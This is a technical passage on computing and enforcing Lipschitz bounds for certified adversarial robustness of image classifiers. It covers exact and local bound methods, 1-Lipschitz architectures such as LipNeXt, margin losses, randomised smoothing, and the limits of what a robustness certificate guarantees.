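Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, turns this into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers:

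1. Calculate limits on each neuron's value over the chosen input region.
2. Give each ReLU a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.
3. Add linear constraints that allow only patterns some input in the region produces.
4. Add further constraints that reproduce the backward pass, so that the gradient becomes a variable too.
5. Let a standard solver maximise the size of the gradient.

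The solver may need exponential time, but it still returns a valid upper bound if the tester stops it early. LipLP, a faster method, allows the 0-or-1 variables to take fractional values and also produces a valid bound.

Branch and bound divides the input region into pieces. For each piece, the program computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and evaluates the gradient at some point to get a lower bound. It discards any piece whose upper bound is below the best lower bound found so far, then splits the remaining pieces and repeats until the upper and lower bounds meet at the exact constant.

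Jordan and Dimakis used exact Lipschitz constants to measure how far off other methods were on two networks. One had 60 hidden neurons and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. They measured its constant over balls of size 0.1 in the maximum norm. The other had ten inputs and 70 hidden neurons and was trained on synthetic data. They bounded its constant over a whole unit cube. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the estimate is exact.

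| Method | What it guarantees | Digits: time | Digits: estimate ÷ exact | Synthetic: time | Synthetic: estimate ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower limit | 0.33 s | 0.58 | 0.30 s | 0.67 |
| CLEVER | Nothing | 20.6 s | 0.63 | 1.8 s | 1.28 |
| LipMIP | Exact value | 69.2 s | 1 | 38.8 s | 1 |
| LipLP | Upper bound | 0.23 s | 1.39 | 0.03 s | 4.62 |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | 0.002 s | 1.63 | 0.001 s | 4.88 |
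| LipSDP | Upper bound | 20.6 s | 2.14 | 2.7 s | 1.39 |
| Product bound | Upper bound | under 0.001 s | 3.13 | under 0.001 s | 10.97 |

The comparison puts LipSDP and the product bound at a disadvantage because both are global bounds for the Euclidean norm. Converting the product bound to the maximum norm multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for the digits. CLEVER, the sampling estimate, was too low on one network and too high on the other, so no fixed correction would turn it into a bound.

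Jordan and Dimakis consider LipMIP unlikely to scale to large image classifiers. They also found that the other methods' errors grew as a network trained, so results on untrained networks may be too optimistic.

### Local bounds and the size of the region

Fast-Lip was nearly as accurate as LipLP on the digits and took about a hundredth of the time. As Luo and colleagues explain, it first calculates the range of each neuron's input over the region. It then sorts the ReLUs into those that are always on, with a slope of 1, those that are always off, with a slope of 0, and those that could be either. Only the last group adds looseness. If that group is empty, the network is linear throughout the region and its Jacobian gives the exact constant.

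Ranges depend on the biases, so they contain the information that LipSDP lacks. In the dead-neuron example, the range of y has no negative values, so the second ReLU is always off and the bound is 0.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to calculate the ranges. If two neurons both lie between −1 and 1, their difference lies between −2 and 2. If the two neurons are always equal, their difference is always 0, but the intervals don't include that relationship. Linear relaxations bound each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the input, so matching terms can cancel. For example, if the input v of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least 0 and at most 3(v + 1)/4, the line that joins the two ends of the curve.

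Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines ranges with semidefinite programming. At each layer, it computes a range for every neuron by taking the neuron's value at the centre of the region and adding and subtracting its Lipschitz bound times the radius. Suppose a ReLU's input is 3 at the centre and has a Lipschitz bound of 2. Within a radius of 1, the input stays between 1 and 5, so the ReLU is always on and its slope is exactly 1. Within a radius of 2, the input could be anywhere from −1 to 7, so the ReLU could be on or off and its slope is only known to be between 0 and 1. The method uses these slope limits to bound the next layer, and repeats the process until it reaches the output.

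A larger radius therefore leaves more neurons undecided, which loosens the bounds for later layers and widens those layers' ranges. Once every ReLU is undecided, the ranges no longer help, and the method has only the slope limits that a global method uses. For this neuron, that happens at a radius of 1.5. Xu and Sivaranjani themselves recommend ECLipsE for large regions, where it gives much the same answer with less computation.

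One experiment compared bounds for an untrained network with five inputs and 30 layers of 128 neurons, at radii of 5, 1/5, 1/25, 1/125, 1/625 and 1/3125. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰ at every radius, while the local bounds fell by many orders of magnitude as the radius shrank. The most accurate local bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and one that is faster to compute dropped sharply at 1/125. At the smallest radii, both came close to 0.0015, the gradient norm at the centre, which no valid bound for the region can go below.

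The same pattern may explain part of Jordan and Dimakis's results. Fast-Lip and LipLP beat LipSDP on the small balls around digits but did much worse on the unit cube, though the two networks also differed in other ways.

Xu and Sivaranjani's largest gains come from favourable cases. Their local bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than the bound from LipSDP applied in blocks on one random network with 40 layers, and more than 10⁹ times smaller on another with 60 layers. Both networks had only five inputs, and gains of this size occur where the output is nearly flat over the region. On a trained MNIST network with three hidden layers and a product bound of 236.4, local bounds made the average certified radius 6.14 times larger over a sample of 20 images. This smaller gain is a better guide to what a tester can expect from a small trained classifier.

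A local bound can only certify a radius within its region. Suppose an image has a margin of 3, and the local bound is 10 within a distance of 0.1. The formula for the certified radius gives 3/(√2 × 10) = 0.21, but the bound may not hold that far out, so the certified radius is only 0.1. If the bound rises to 20 within a distance of 0.2, the formula gives 0.106, which is valid because it lies inside the region. The tester has to try regions of several sizes and keep the largest certified radius.

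### Comparing the bound with a measured lower limit

The ratio of an upper bound to a measured lower bound, such as the largest Jacobian norm found by a search, shows how loose the upper bound may be. Both figures must refer to the same outputs, norms and region. No better method can reduce the upper bound, or enlarge the certified radii calculated from it, by more than this ratio, which was 2.9 in the earlier two-input example.

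If the ratio of the bound to the measurement is close to 1, both must be accurate. A large ratio is harder to interpret because either a loose bound or a weak search can cause it. For the digits network, the product bound was 3.13 times the exact Lipschitz constant, and the largest sampled gradient was 0.58 times that constant. The ratio was therefore 5.4, and a tester who didn't know the exact constant could have blamed the product bound for all of it.

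In the extreme case of the 30-layer network, the product bound is about 2 × 10¹³ times the gradient norm at the centre. This ratio is a poor measure of how loose the bound is over the ball of radius 5, because the gradient may be much steeper elsewhere in the ball. For the smallest ball, the local upper bound is only slightly above the gradient norm at the centre, so the product bound is too large by about that factor.

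When the ratio is large, it makes sense to start with whichever bound is quicker to improve. For a small network, rescaling the weights takes less than a minute and ECLipsE takes a few minutes. A longer gradient search may raise the lower bound. If the ratio is still large, the true constant remains uncertain by that factor.

A ratio below 1 means that at least one of the figures is wrong. The supposed upper bound may come from a heuristic. SeqLip, for example, reduces the product bound according to how well the worst directions of neighbouring layers line up, but Fazlyab and colleagues warn that its approximate search can give a value below the true constant. The lower limit can be wrong too. Jordan and Dimakis point out that 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but standard software reports a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it treats the slope of ReLU there as 0.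 They prove that almost no choice of weights causes this problem, but it is easy to check for by measuring again at a slightly different input.

The acceptable looseness depends on the guarantee required. If an image has a margin of 3 and the application requires a certified radius of 0.1, the local constant within that radius must be at most 3/(√2 × 0.1), or about 21. An upper bound of 18 is then good enough, even if the true constant is 6. If a search has already found a gradient that puts the constant at 30 or more, no Lipschitz bound over that radius can certify the image, although its predicted class may still be stable. If the lower limit is 10 and the upper bound is 40, a tighter method is worth trying, because the bound needs to fall by a factor of 1.9 and could fall by a factor of up to 4.

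## Building a network whose bound is known in advance

A designer can choose the bound before training and train only networks that satisfy it, whereas all the methods so far start from a finished network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. A single forward pass then gives both the prediction and its certified radius, which is the margin divided by √2. The choice of 1 is a convention, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the certified radii.

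### Three places to impose the limit

Brau and colleagues group the constructions by where they impose the limit: in the training loss, in the formula for the weights, or in the optimiser that updates the weights. Most rely on orthogonal matrices. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW equals the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths, so all its singular values are 1.

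*Parseval Networks* put the limit into the loss, by adding a penalty for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. With suitable step sizes, one gradient step on the penalty changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But there is time for only a few such steps after each weight update, and the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away again. The singular values end up near 1, some of them possibly above it, so the designer still has to compute the norms of the trained layers.

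Reparameterisation removes that uncertainty. The optimiser adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where the formula Φ gives a 1-Lipschitz layer for every θ. Four common choices are:

| Layer | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ / ‖θ‖, with ‖θ‖ the spectral norm | Scales the largest singular value to 1 and the others in proportion |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ | Always gives an orthogonal matrix |
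| AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) | θD^(−1/2), with D diagonal and each entry the sum of absolute values in that row of θᵀθ | Shrinks each column according to its length and its overlap with the others |
| SLL (a residual layer) | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b), with the same D in the simplest version | Includes the activation in the layer |

For a 2 by 2 matrix, the Cayley formula uses only the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ, and every value of that difference gives a rotation. AOL keeps columns that reinforce each other from raising the spectral norm above 1. If a matrix's two columns are the same vector of length 1, AOL divides both by √2, which lowers the spectral norm from √2 to 1.

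With a single neuron, θ = 1 and b = 0, an SLL layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so the layer's slope is always between −1 and 1, which gives a Lipschitz bound of 1. The general rule for residual blocks would give a looser bound of 1 + 2 = 3.

Training has to evaluate Φ and differentiate through it at every step. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the designer can store W after training and use it like any other weight matrix. But for convolutions, which slide one small set of weights across an image, the Cayley version still needs two Fourier transforms per layer after training.

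Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, put the limit into the optimiser. Each weight matrix starts out orthogonal, and every update multiplies it by a small rotation:

W ← W · exp(Δ), with Δᵀ = −Δ.

The optimiser calculates Δ from the gradient and multiplies W by the exponential of Δ. This exponential is always a rotation, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but an approximation is accurate when the learning rate, and therefore Δ, is small. For the smallest updates, Hu and colleagues use I + Δ + Δ²/2, which stretches some directions by up to two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate, so the optimiser replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the data.

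This optimiser works on square matrices, not on convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping the sign of the pixel values. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts. Each block moves a quarter of the channels by one pixel, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

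### Why orthogonal layers make the product bound tight

The product bound is loose when the directions that each layer amplifies most don't line up. This can't happen with orthogonal layers, because they preserve the size of every change, whatever its direction. A stack of them therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth, which equals the product bound.

Spectral normalisation does not achieve this, because it limits only the largest singular value. Suppose one layer halves the first coordinate and the next halves the second. Each has a spectral norm of 1, but together they halve every change. Ten such pairs shrink every change to about a thousandth while the product bound stays at 1, so the certified radii are about a thousand times smaller than the true constant would justify. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin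 Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* that stacks of 1-Lipschitz layers can shrink changes too much, and they give each layer an adjustable bound.

Activations can shrink changes too, because a ReLU that is off discards them. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proposed GroupSort, which splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each one. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of any small change. If every weight matrix is square and orthogonal and every activation is MaxMin, the network's Jacobian is orthogonal at almost every input.

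Even then, a certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the nearest error. The formula assumes that the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary, but the direction of steepest descent can change along the way.

### What the limit prevents a network from representing

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued that limiting the product bound restricts a ReLU network more than limiting its true Lipschitz constant would. Their example is the absolute value function, which has a constant of 1, but a ReLU network that computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a product bound of 2.

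They proved that, in the maximum norm, no network made of plain ReLU layers can do better. Their proof takes a function of one number and adds up the sizes of all the changes in its slope, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends. The slope of |x| changes from −1 to 1, a change of 2, and both end slopes have size 1, so the total is 4. Applying ReLU to a function cannot increase this total, and a network with a product bound of k has a total of at most 2k. The absolute value therefore needs a product bound of at least 2. The slope of sin x never stops alternating, so its total is infinite and no finite product bound is enough, although both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

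Anil and colleagues proved a related result for the Euclidean norm. It applies to networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activation functions are 1-Lipschitz, nondecreasing and applied to each neuron separately. If such a network has a single output whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. In two-class certification, the ideal score is the signed distance to the decision boundary, because its certified radii equal the distances to the nearest errors. The gradient of this score has length 1 almost everywhere, so a ReLU network with these weight limits can compute it only if the boundary is flat.

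The theorem does not apply to MaxMin because MaxMin acts on neurons in pairs. For example, a network can compute |x| by first mapping x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the next layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both weight matrices have a norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. With ReLU in place of MaxMin, the largest multiple of |x| that weights of the same norms can produce from this pair is |x|/2.

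Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof is for the maximum norm and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm. Residual layers are an alternative to GroupSort. For example, a single-neuron SLL layer can compute −|x| with a bound of 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ordinary ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed, bounded region. It is unknown whether the same is true for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers have.

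Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that requiring a network to be 1-Lipschitz does not limit its accuracy. Dividing the scores of any network by its Lipschitz constant L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that picks the same class for every input. To demonstrate the point, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels. The network reached 99.96% accuracy on these labels, which it could only have memorised. They blame the loss function for the poor accuracy that other researchers had reported for such networks.

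The two positions are compatible because rescaling the scores does not enlarge the certified radii. A norm-limited ReLU network can therefore be as accurate as any other ReLU network, but its certificates may understate how robust it is. The disagreement is about how large a certified radius a designer can get at a given accuracy.

Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. In principle, a function with a low Lipschitz constant could therefore classify those images correctly with a certified radius of 2.29, about 16 times the 36/255 that researchers usually test. But the function in their proof puts a separate bump around each training image, and they expect it to do badly on new images. In their experiments with handwritten digits, strengthening the penalty on the product bound reduced accuracy and eventually stopped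 enlarging the certified region, even on the training images.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network that gives every class the same score is 1-Lipschitz, but all its certified radii are zero. The margins have to come from the training loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. An unconstrained network can keep reducing it by scaling up its scores. When Béthune and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

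A 1-Lipschitz network can't freely scale up its scores to lower the loss. If the correct class scores 0.3 higher than each of the nine other classes, the certified radius is 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21, which exceeds the target of 36/255 ≈ 0.14. But softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 13%, so the loss is still large and training keeps adjusting the weights for an image that already meets the target.

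Brau and colleagues give a version of cross-entropy with two adjustments. It subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and multiplies the resulting loss by t:

t · cross-entropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e)/t)),

where F(x) is the vector of scores and e is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The offset sets the required margin. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a target radius ε, a typical value is √2 · ε, or 0.2 when ε = 36/255. An image with a margin of 0.1 then counts as misclassified until its margin exceeds 0.2.

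The temperature determines how much each image influences training. Suppose there are two classes, the offset is 0.2, and two images have margins of 0.1 and 1. The table shows how quickly the loss falls as each margin grows.

| Temperature | Margin 0.1 | Margin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

At the low temperature, training focuses almost entirely on the image whose margin misses the target. At the high temperature, it also keeps widening a margin that is already five times the target. This raises certified accuracy at large radii, but training then focuses less on images near the boundary, so clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) falls.

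Béthune and colleagues analysed the extreme case, in which training maximises only the average margin. They proved that for some pairs of classes that never overlap, the resulting classifier is wrong almost half the time. With a well-chosen temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their temperature multiplies the scores rather than dividing them, so a high value favours accuracy.

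Fazlyab and colleagues' 2023 method trains a network to increase the certified radius directly. For each rival class, it divides the difference between the correct class's score and the rival's by a Lipschitz bound on that difference. Training increases a smooth approximation of the smallest quotient.

### What the best networks achieve

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, still appears to have the strongest results for certificates of this kind as of late 2026. All the radii are Euclidean.

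| Test | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no extra data | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% at 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% at 36/255 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% at 36/255 |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |

The two ImageNet rows describe separate models, and the one trained for a radius of 1 has clean accuracy 16 points lower than the other. The CIFAR-10 results also fall quickly as the radius grows. Without extra data, 43.3% of test images have a certified radius of at least 108/255. An older AOL network reaches 49.0% at that radius, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

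Generated images account for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Adding them to the training set of the 256-million-parameter model raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, and doubling the model's size added another 2.5 points. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so further gains require rapidly growing amounts of data.

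On ImageNet, LipNeXt's advantage over earlier Lipschitz networks depends on the comparison. At a radius of 1, it certified 22.4% of images, against 14.2% for the previous best Lipschitz network in Hu and colleagues' comparison. At 36/255, BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% when trained without generated images and 40.7% with them. LipNeXt reached 41.2% without them, but with 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 57.0% is still well below that of unconstrained classifiers.

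In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared how two fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 behave under attack. Both classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly, but the first had a product bound of 15.2 and the second 7,618.8. They trained the first with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm, and after each update they reduced any singular values that were close to a chosen cap. They trained the second with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

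They then attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with changes of increasing Euclidean size. The networks were equally accurate on clean images but differed greatly in robustness. As the changes grew, the accuracy of the network with the lower bound declined gradually. The other network initially gave the correct class a higher average probability, but that probability dropped sharply.

The ratio between the bounds, about 500, does not measure that difference, because product bounds can be loose by different amounts. The experiment also changed both the optimiser and the constraint. The bounds use the root-mean-square norm, which divides the Euclidean length by the square root of the number of values. With 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the bounds correspond to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435.

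### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

LipNeXt's certified accuracy kept rising as its layers became wider. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width raised it from 22.9% to 30.0% at a radius of 1. A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offers one possible reason. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples with d input values each, and fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

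√(nd/p).

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but a network of that size has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about nd parameters.

A simplified version of the proof uses random labels of +1 and −1. It starts with one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data. Many high-dimensional distributions have a property called isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at most inputs. The chance that the chosen function fits all n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

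Applying the theorem to real images takes some guesswork, because d should be the number of directions in which the images really vary, not the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust models for ImageNet need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, though they call this speculative. LipNeXt's largest model has fewer, at 2 × 10⁹.

The result also depends on its assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for more general distributions, about n parameters may be enough. Bubeck and Sellke measured fit by squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends laws of this kind to common classification losses. A designer can avoid the requirement by stopping training before the model fits the noise. The theorem rules out small smooth models, but it doesn't guarantee that training a large model will produce a smooth one.

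### Whether a simple penalty is enough

Spare parameters may also explain why a much simpler method works. Kuang and colleagues trained networks by adding the product bound, multiplied by a weight μ, to the loss. The training program periodically multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so μ grows while the bound is above the target and shrinks once it is below. A large network can compute nearly the same function with many different sets of weights, and the penalty favours sets with a small product bound. The bound gets tighter during training without semidefinite programming.

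They also replaced ReLU with an activation that maps each hidden value v to the pair (cos v, sin v). A small change in v changes the pair by a vector of the same length, because sin²v + cos²v = 1. This activation therefore never discards a small change, unlike a ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input.

A test on handwritten digits compared this method with four elaborate constructions, including AOL and SLL, at ten target bounds from 10 to 100. This method had the lowest training loss at seven of the bounds. CPL, a residual layer related to SLL, had the lowest loss at the three tightest. The choice of activation mattered most when the bound was tight. With ReLU instead of the cosine-sine activation, the same penalty gave six times the loss at a bound of 10, but less than twice the loss at 100. This fits the argument of Huster and colleagues that a small product bound is especially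 restrictive for plain ReLU layers.

The practical gain on this task was negligible, since every method had a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% at every bound. The methods differed more in a second experiment, where the networks had to compress images of digits and reconstruct them without expanding any distance, as measured in a norm that each network learned. The cosine-sine networks had 12% to 24% less error than principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other constructions did noticeably better than the linear method. These included networks with MaxMin, which can represent nonlinear functions without wasting any of the bound, so being able to represent a function doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

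There is also some evidence for simple penalties on a larger task. Hu and colleagues list results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with generated images. One network that used a Lipschitz penalty reached a certified accuracy of 78.1% at a radius of 36/255, and six reparameterised networks reached between 76.4% and 78.3%. The penalty is competitive there, but it requires estimating the norms by power iteration during training, which Hu and colleagues found became unstable on ImageNet with low-precision arithmetic.

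### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a known bound to almost any classifier without constraining its weights. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names it and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for Euclidean certificates. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common class. The certificate applies only to this vote, and the original classifier remains just as fragile when used without the noise.

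Let p be the probability that a classifier assigns a particular class to x after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added. Let Ψ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Then Ψ⁻¹(p), as a function of x, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any classifier.

A flat decision boundary shows where this number comes from. If x is a distance r from the boundary, its noisy copy stays on the same side with probability p = Ψ(r/σ). Applying Ψ⁻¹ gives Ψ⁻¹(p) = r/σ, which changes by 1/σ per unit of distance, the most that any boundary allows.

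If the two most common classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Doubling σ would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but more noise makes the copies harder to classify. The original classifier usually needs to be trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that one smoothing method certified 10.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 without such training and 55.7% with it. That comparison used a different kind of noise and the Manhattan norm.

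Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the tester estimates them from samples and uses a cautious lower limit for p₁. Even a unanimous vote can't prove that p₁ is 1. The table shows the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify with 99.9% confidence when σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p₁ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
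| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. Hu and colleagues say that certification typically takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, and that most researchers therefore test no more than 1,000 images. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one pass per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certifying almost ten times faster by estimating the effect of the noise with a linear approximation of the network around each input.

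The certificate can also be wrong by chance. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure may issue an invalid certificate for up to one image in a thousand, and Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unacceptable where security is critical. Lowering it to one in a million takes about twice as many unanimous votes for the same radius. Where a small, known failure rate is tolerable, the larger drawback is therefore that every prediction needs thousands of passes.

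## Checking what a certificate covers

Suppose a supplier offers an image classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 70% at a radius of 36/255. Even if the theorem behind that figure is correct, the buyer still has to check what the figure guarantees and whether the program calculated it correctly.

### Is the prediction stable or correct?

The certified radius depends on the margin of the class the model predicts, whether or not that class is right. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require having the true answer at prediction time. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "7" is stable at every radius. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use such a classifier to show that stability alone does not make a classifier useful.

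Trained models also get certificates for wrong answers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives both the share of test inputs that have a certificate and the share that have a certificate and are classified correctly. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share with a certified wrong answer.

| Test set | Accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong |
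|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 57.7% | 46.1% | 36.0% | 10.2% |
| HIGGS (particle physics, two classes) | 71.9% | 82.9% | 62.7% | 20.2% |

More of the HIGGS model's predictions are certified than are correct, and about 72% of its errors are certified. Its certified robust accuracy, which counts only predictions that are both correct and certified, is 62.7%. A supplier who quotes 82.9% instead is counting certified errors too.

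In use, the certificate applies to the input the model receives, which someone may already have altered. If the alteration was no larger than the certified radius, the original input has the same predicted class. But an attacker who can make larger changes may be able to move a photograph far enough into the region of a wrong class that the wrong answer also has a valid certificate.

### How large is the radius?

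A Euclidean radius is easier to judge in grey levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of size ε spread evenly over the image changes each value by ε/√3,072. For ε = 36/255, this is 0.65 of a grey level on a scale of 0 to 255. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an evenly spread change of size ε = 1 changes each value by 0.66 of a level.

An attacker can also concentrate the same change on fewer values. If k values change equally, each can change by 255ε/√k grey levels.

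| Where the change goes | CIFAR-10, ε = 36/255 | 224 by 224 image, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 0.65 levels | 0.66 levels |
| A 10 by 10 patch, all three colours | 2.1 levels | 14.7 levels |
| One pixel, all three colours | 20.8 levels | 147 levels |
| One colour of one pixel | 36 levels | 255 levels |

The certificate for the larger image covers any change to one colour channel of one pixel, but not a change of one pixel from black to white, which has size √3, or about 1.73. Neither certificate covers a sticker or scratch of noticeable size and contrast.

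The meaning of a certified radius also depends on the norm and the units. Murray certifies MNIST images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3. If every pixel changes by the same amount, this radius allows a change of up to 0.3/28 = 0.0107 per pixel, or 2.7 grey levels. In the maximum norm, a radius of 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 76 levels. Many programs rescale their inputs before the network receives them. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 0.14 in the rescaled units is 0.035 in the original ones.

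### Does the distance match the changes that matter?

Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by one grey level is a Euclidean change of √3,072/255 = 0.22, which is outside the radius of 36/255. For the 224 by 224 image, the same brightening is a change of 1.52, which is outside a radius of 1. One grey level is the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and nobody would notice it. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the model will classify the brighter image correctly, although it may well do so.

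Small movements can produce even larger distances. Suppose a white "1" on a black background is a vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 white, an L2 distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that slight rotations also produce large distances, while removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the distance is small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in these norms may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

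A certificate that covers too little is still safe to rely on within its radius, but a radius can also be so large that it includes images of something else. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten "3" that becomes a "5" when 20 pixels change. The Euclidean size of that change is at most √20, or about 4.5, which is smaller than the change from moving the "1" by one pixel. A model that correctly labels the "3" with a certified radius of 5 would be guaranteed to label the "5" as a "3" too.

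This failure, called excessive invariance, occurs when the true answer changes but the model's answer stays the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that they could change the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. In 2019, they tested whether this could happen within the distances that robust models are supposed to tolerate.

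For each test digit, researchers slightly rotated and shifted training images of other classes and picked the closest match. They then altered the test digit to resemble that match, within a fixed limit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. With a limit on the number of changed pixels, people's labels changed for 55% of the altered digits, with a median of 25 pixels changed. With a limit of 0.3 in the maximum norm, people's labels changed for 21%.

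Tramèr and colleagues also tested a limit of 0.4 and edited 50 digits by hand. They counted a label as changed when at least 70% of the people labeling the digits agreed on a new one. At 0.4, the automatic method changed 37% of the labels, and hand editing changed 88%.

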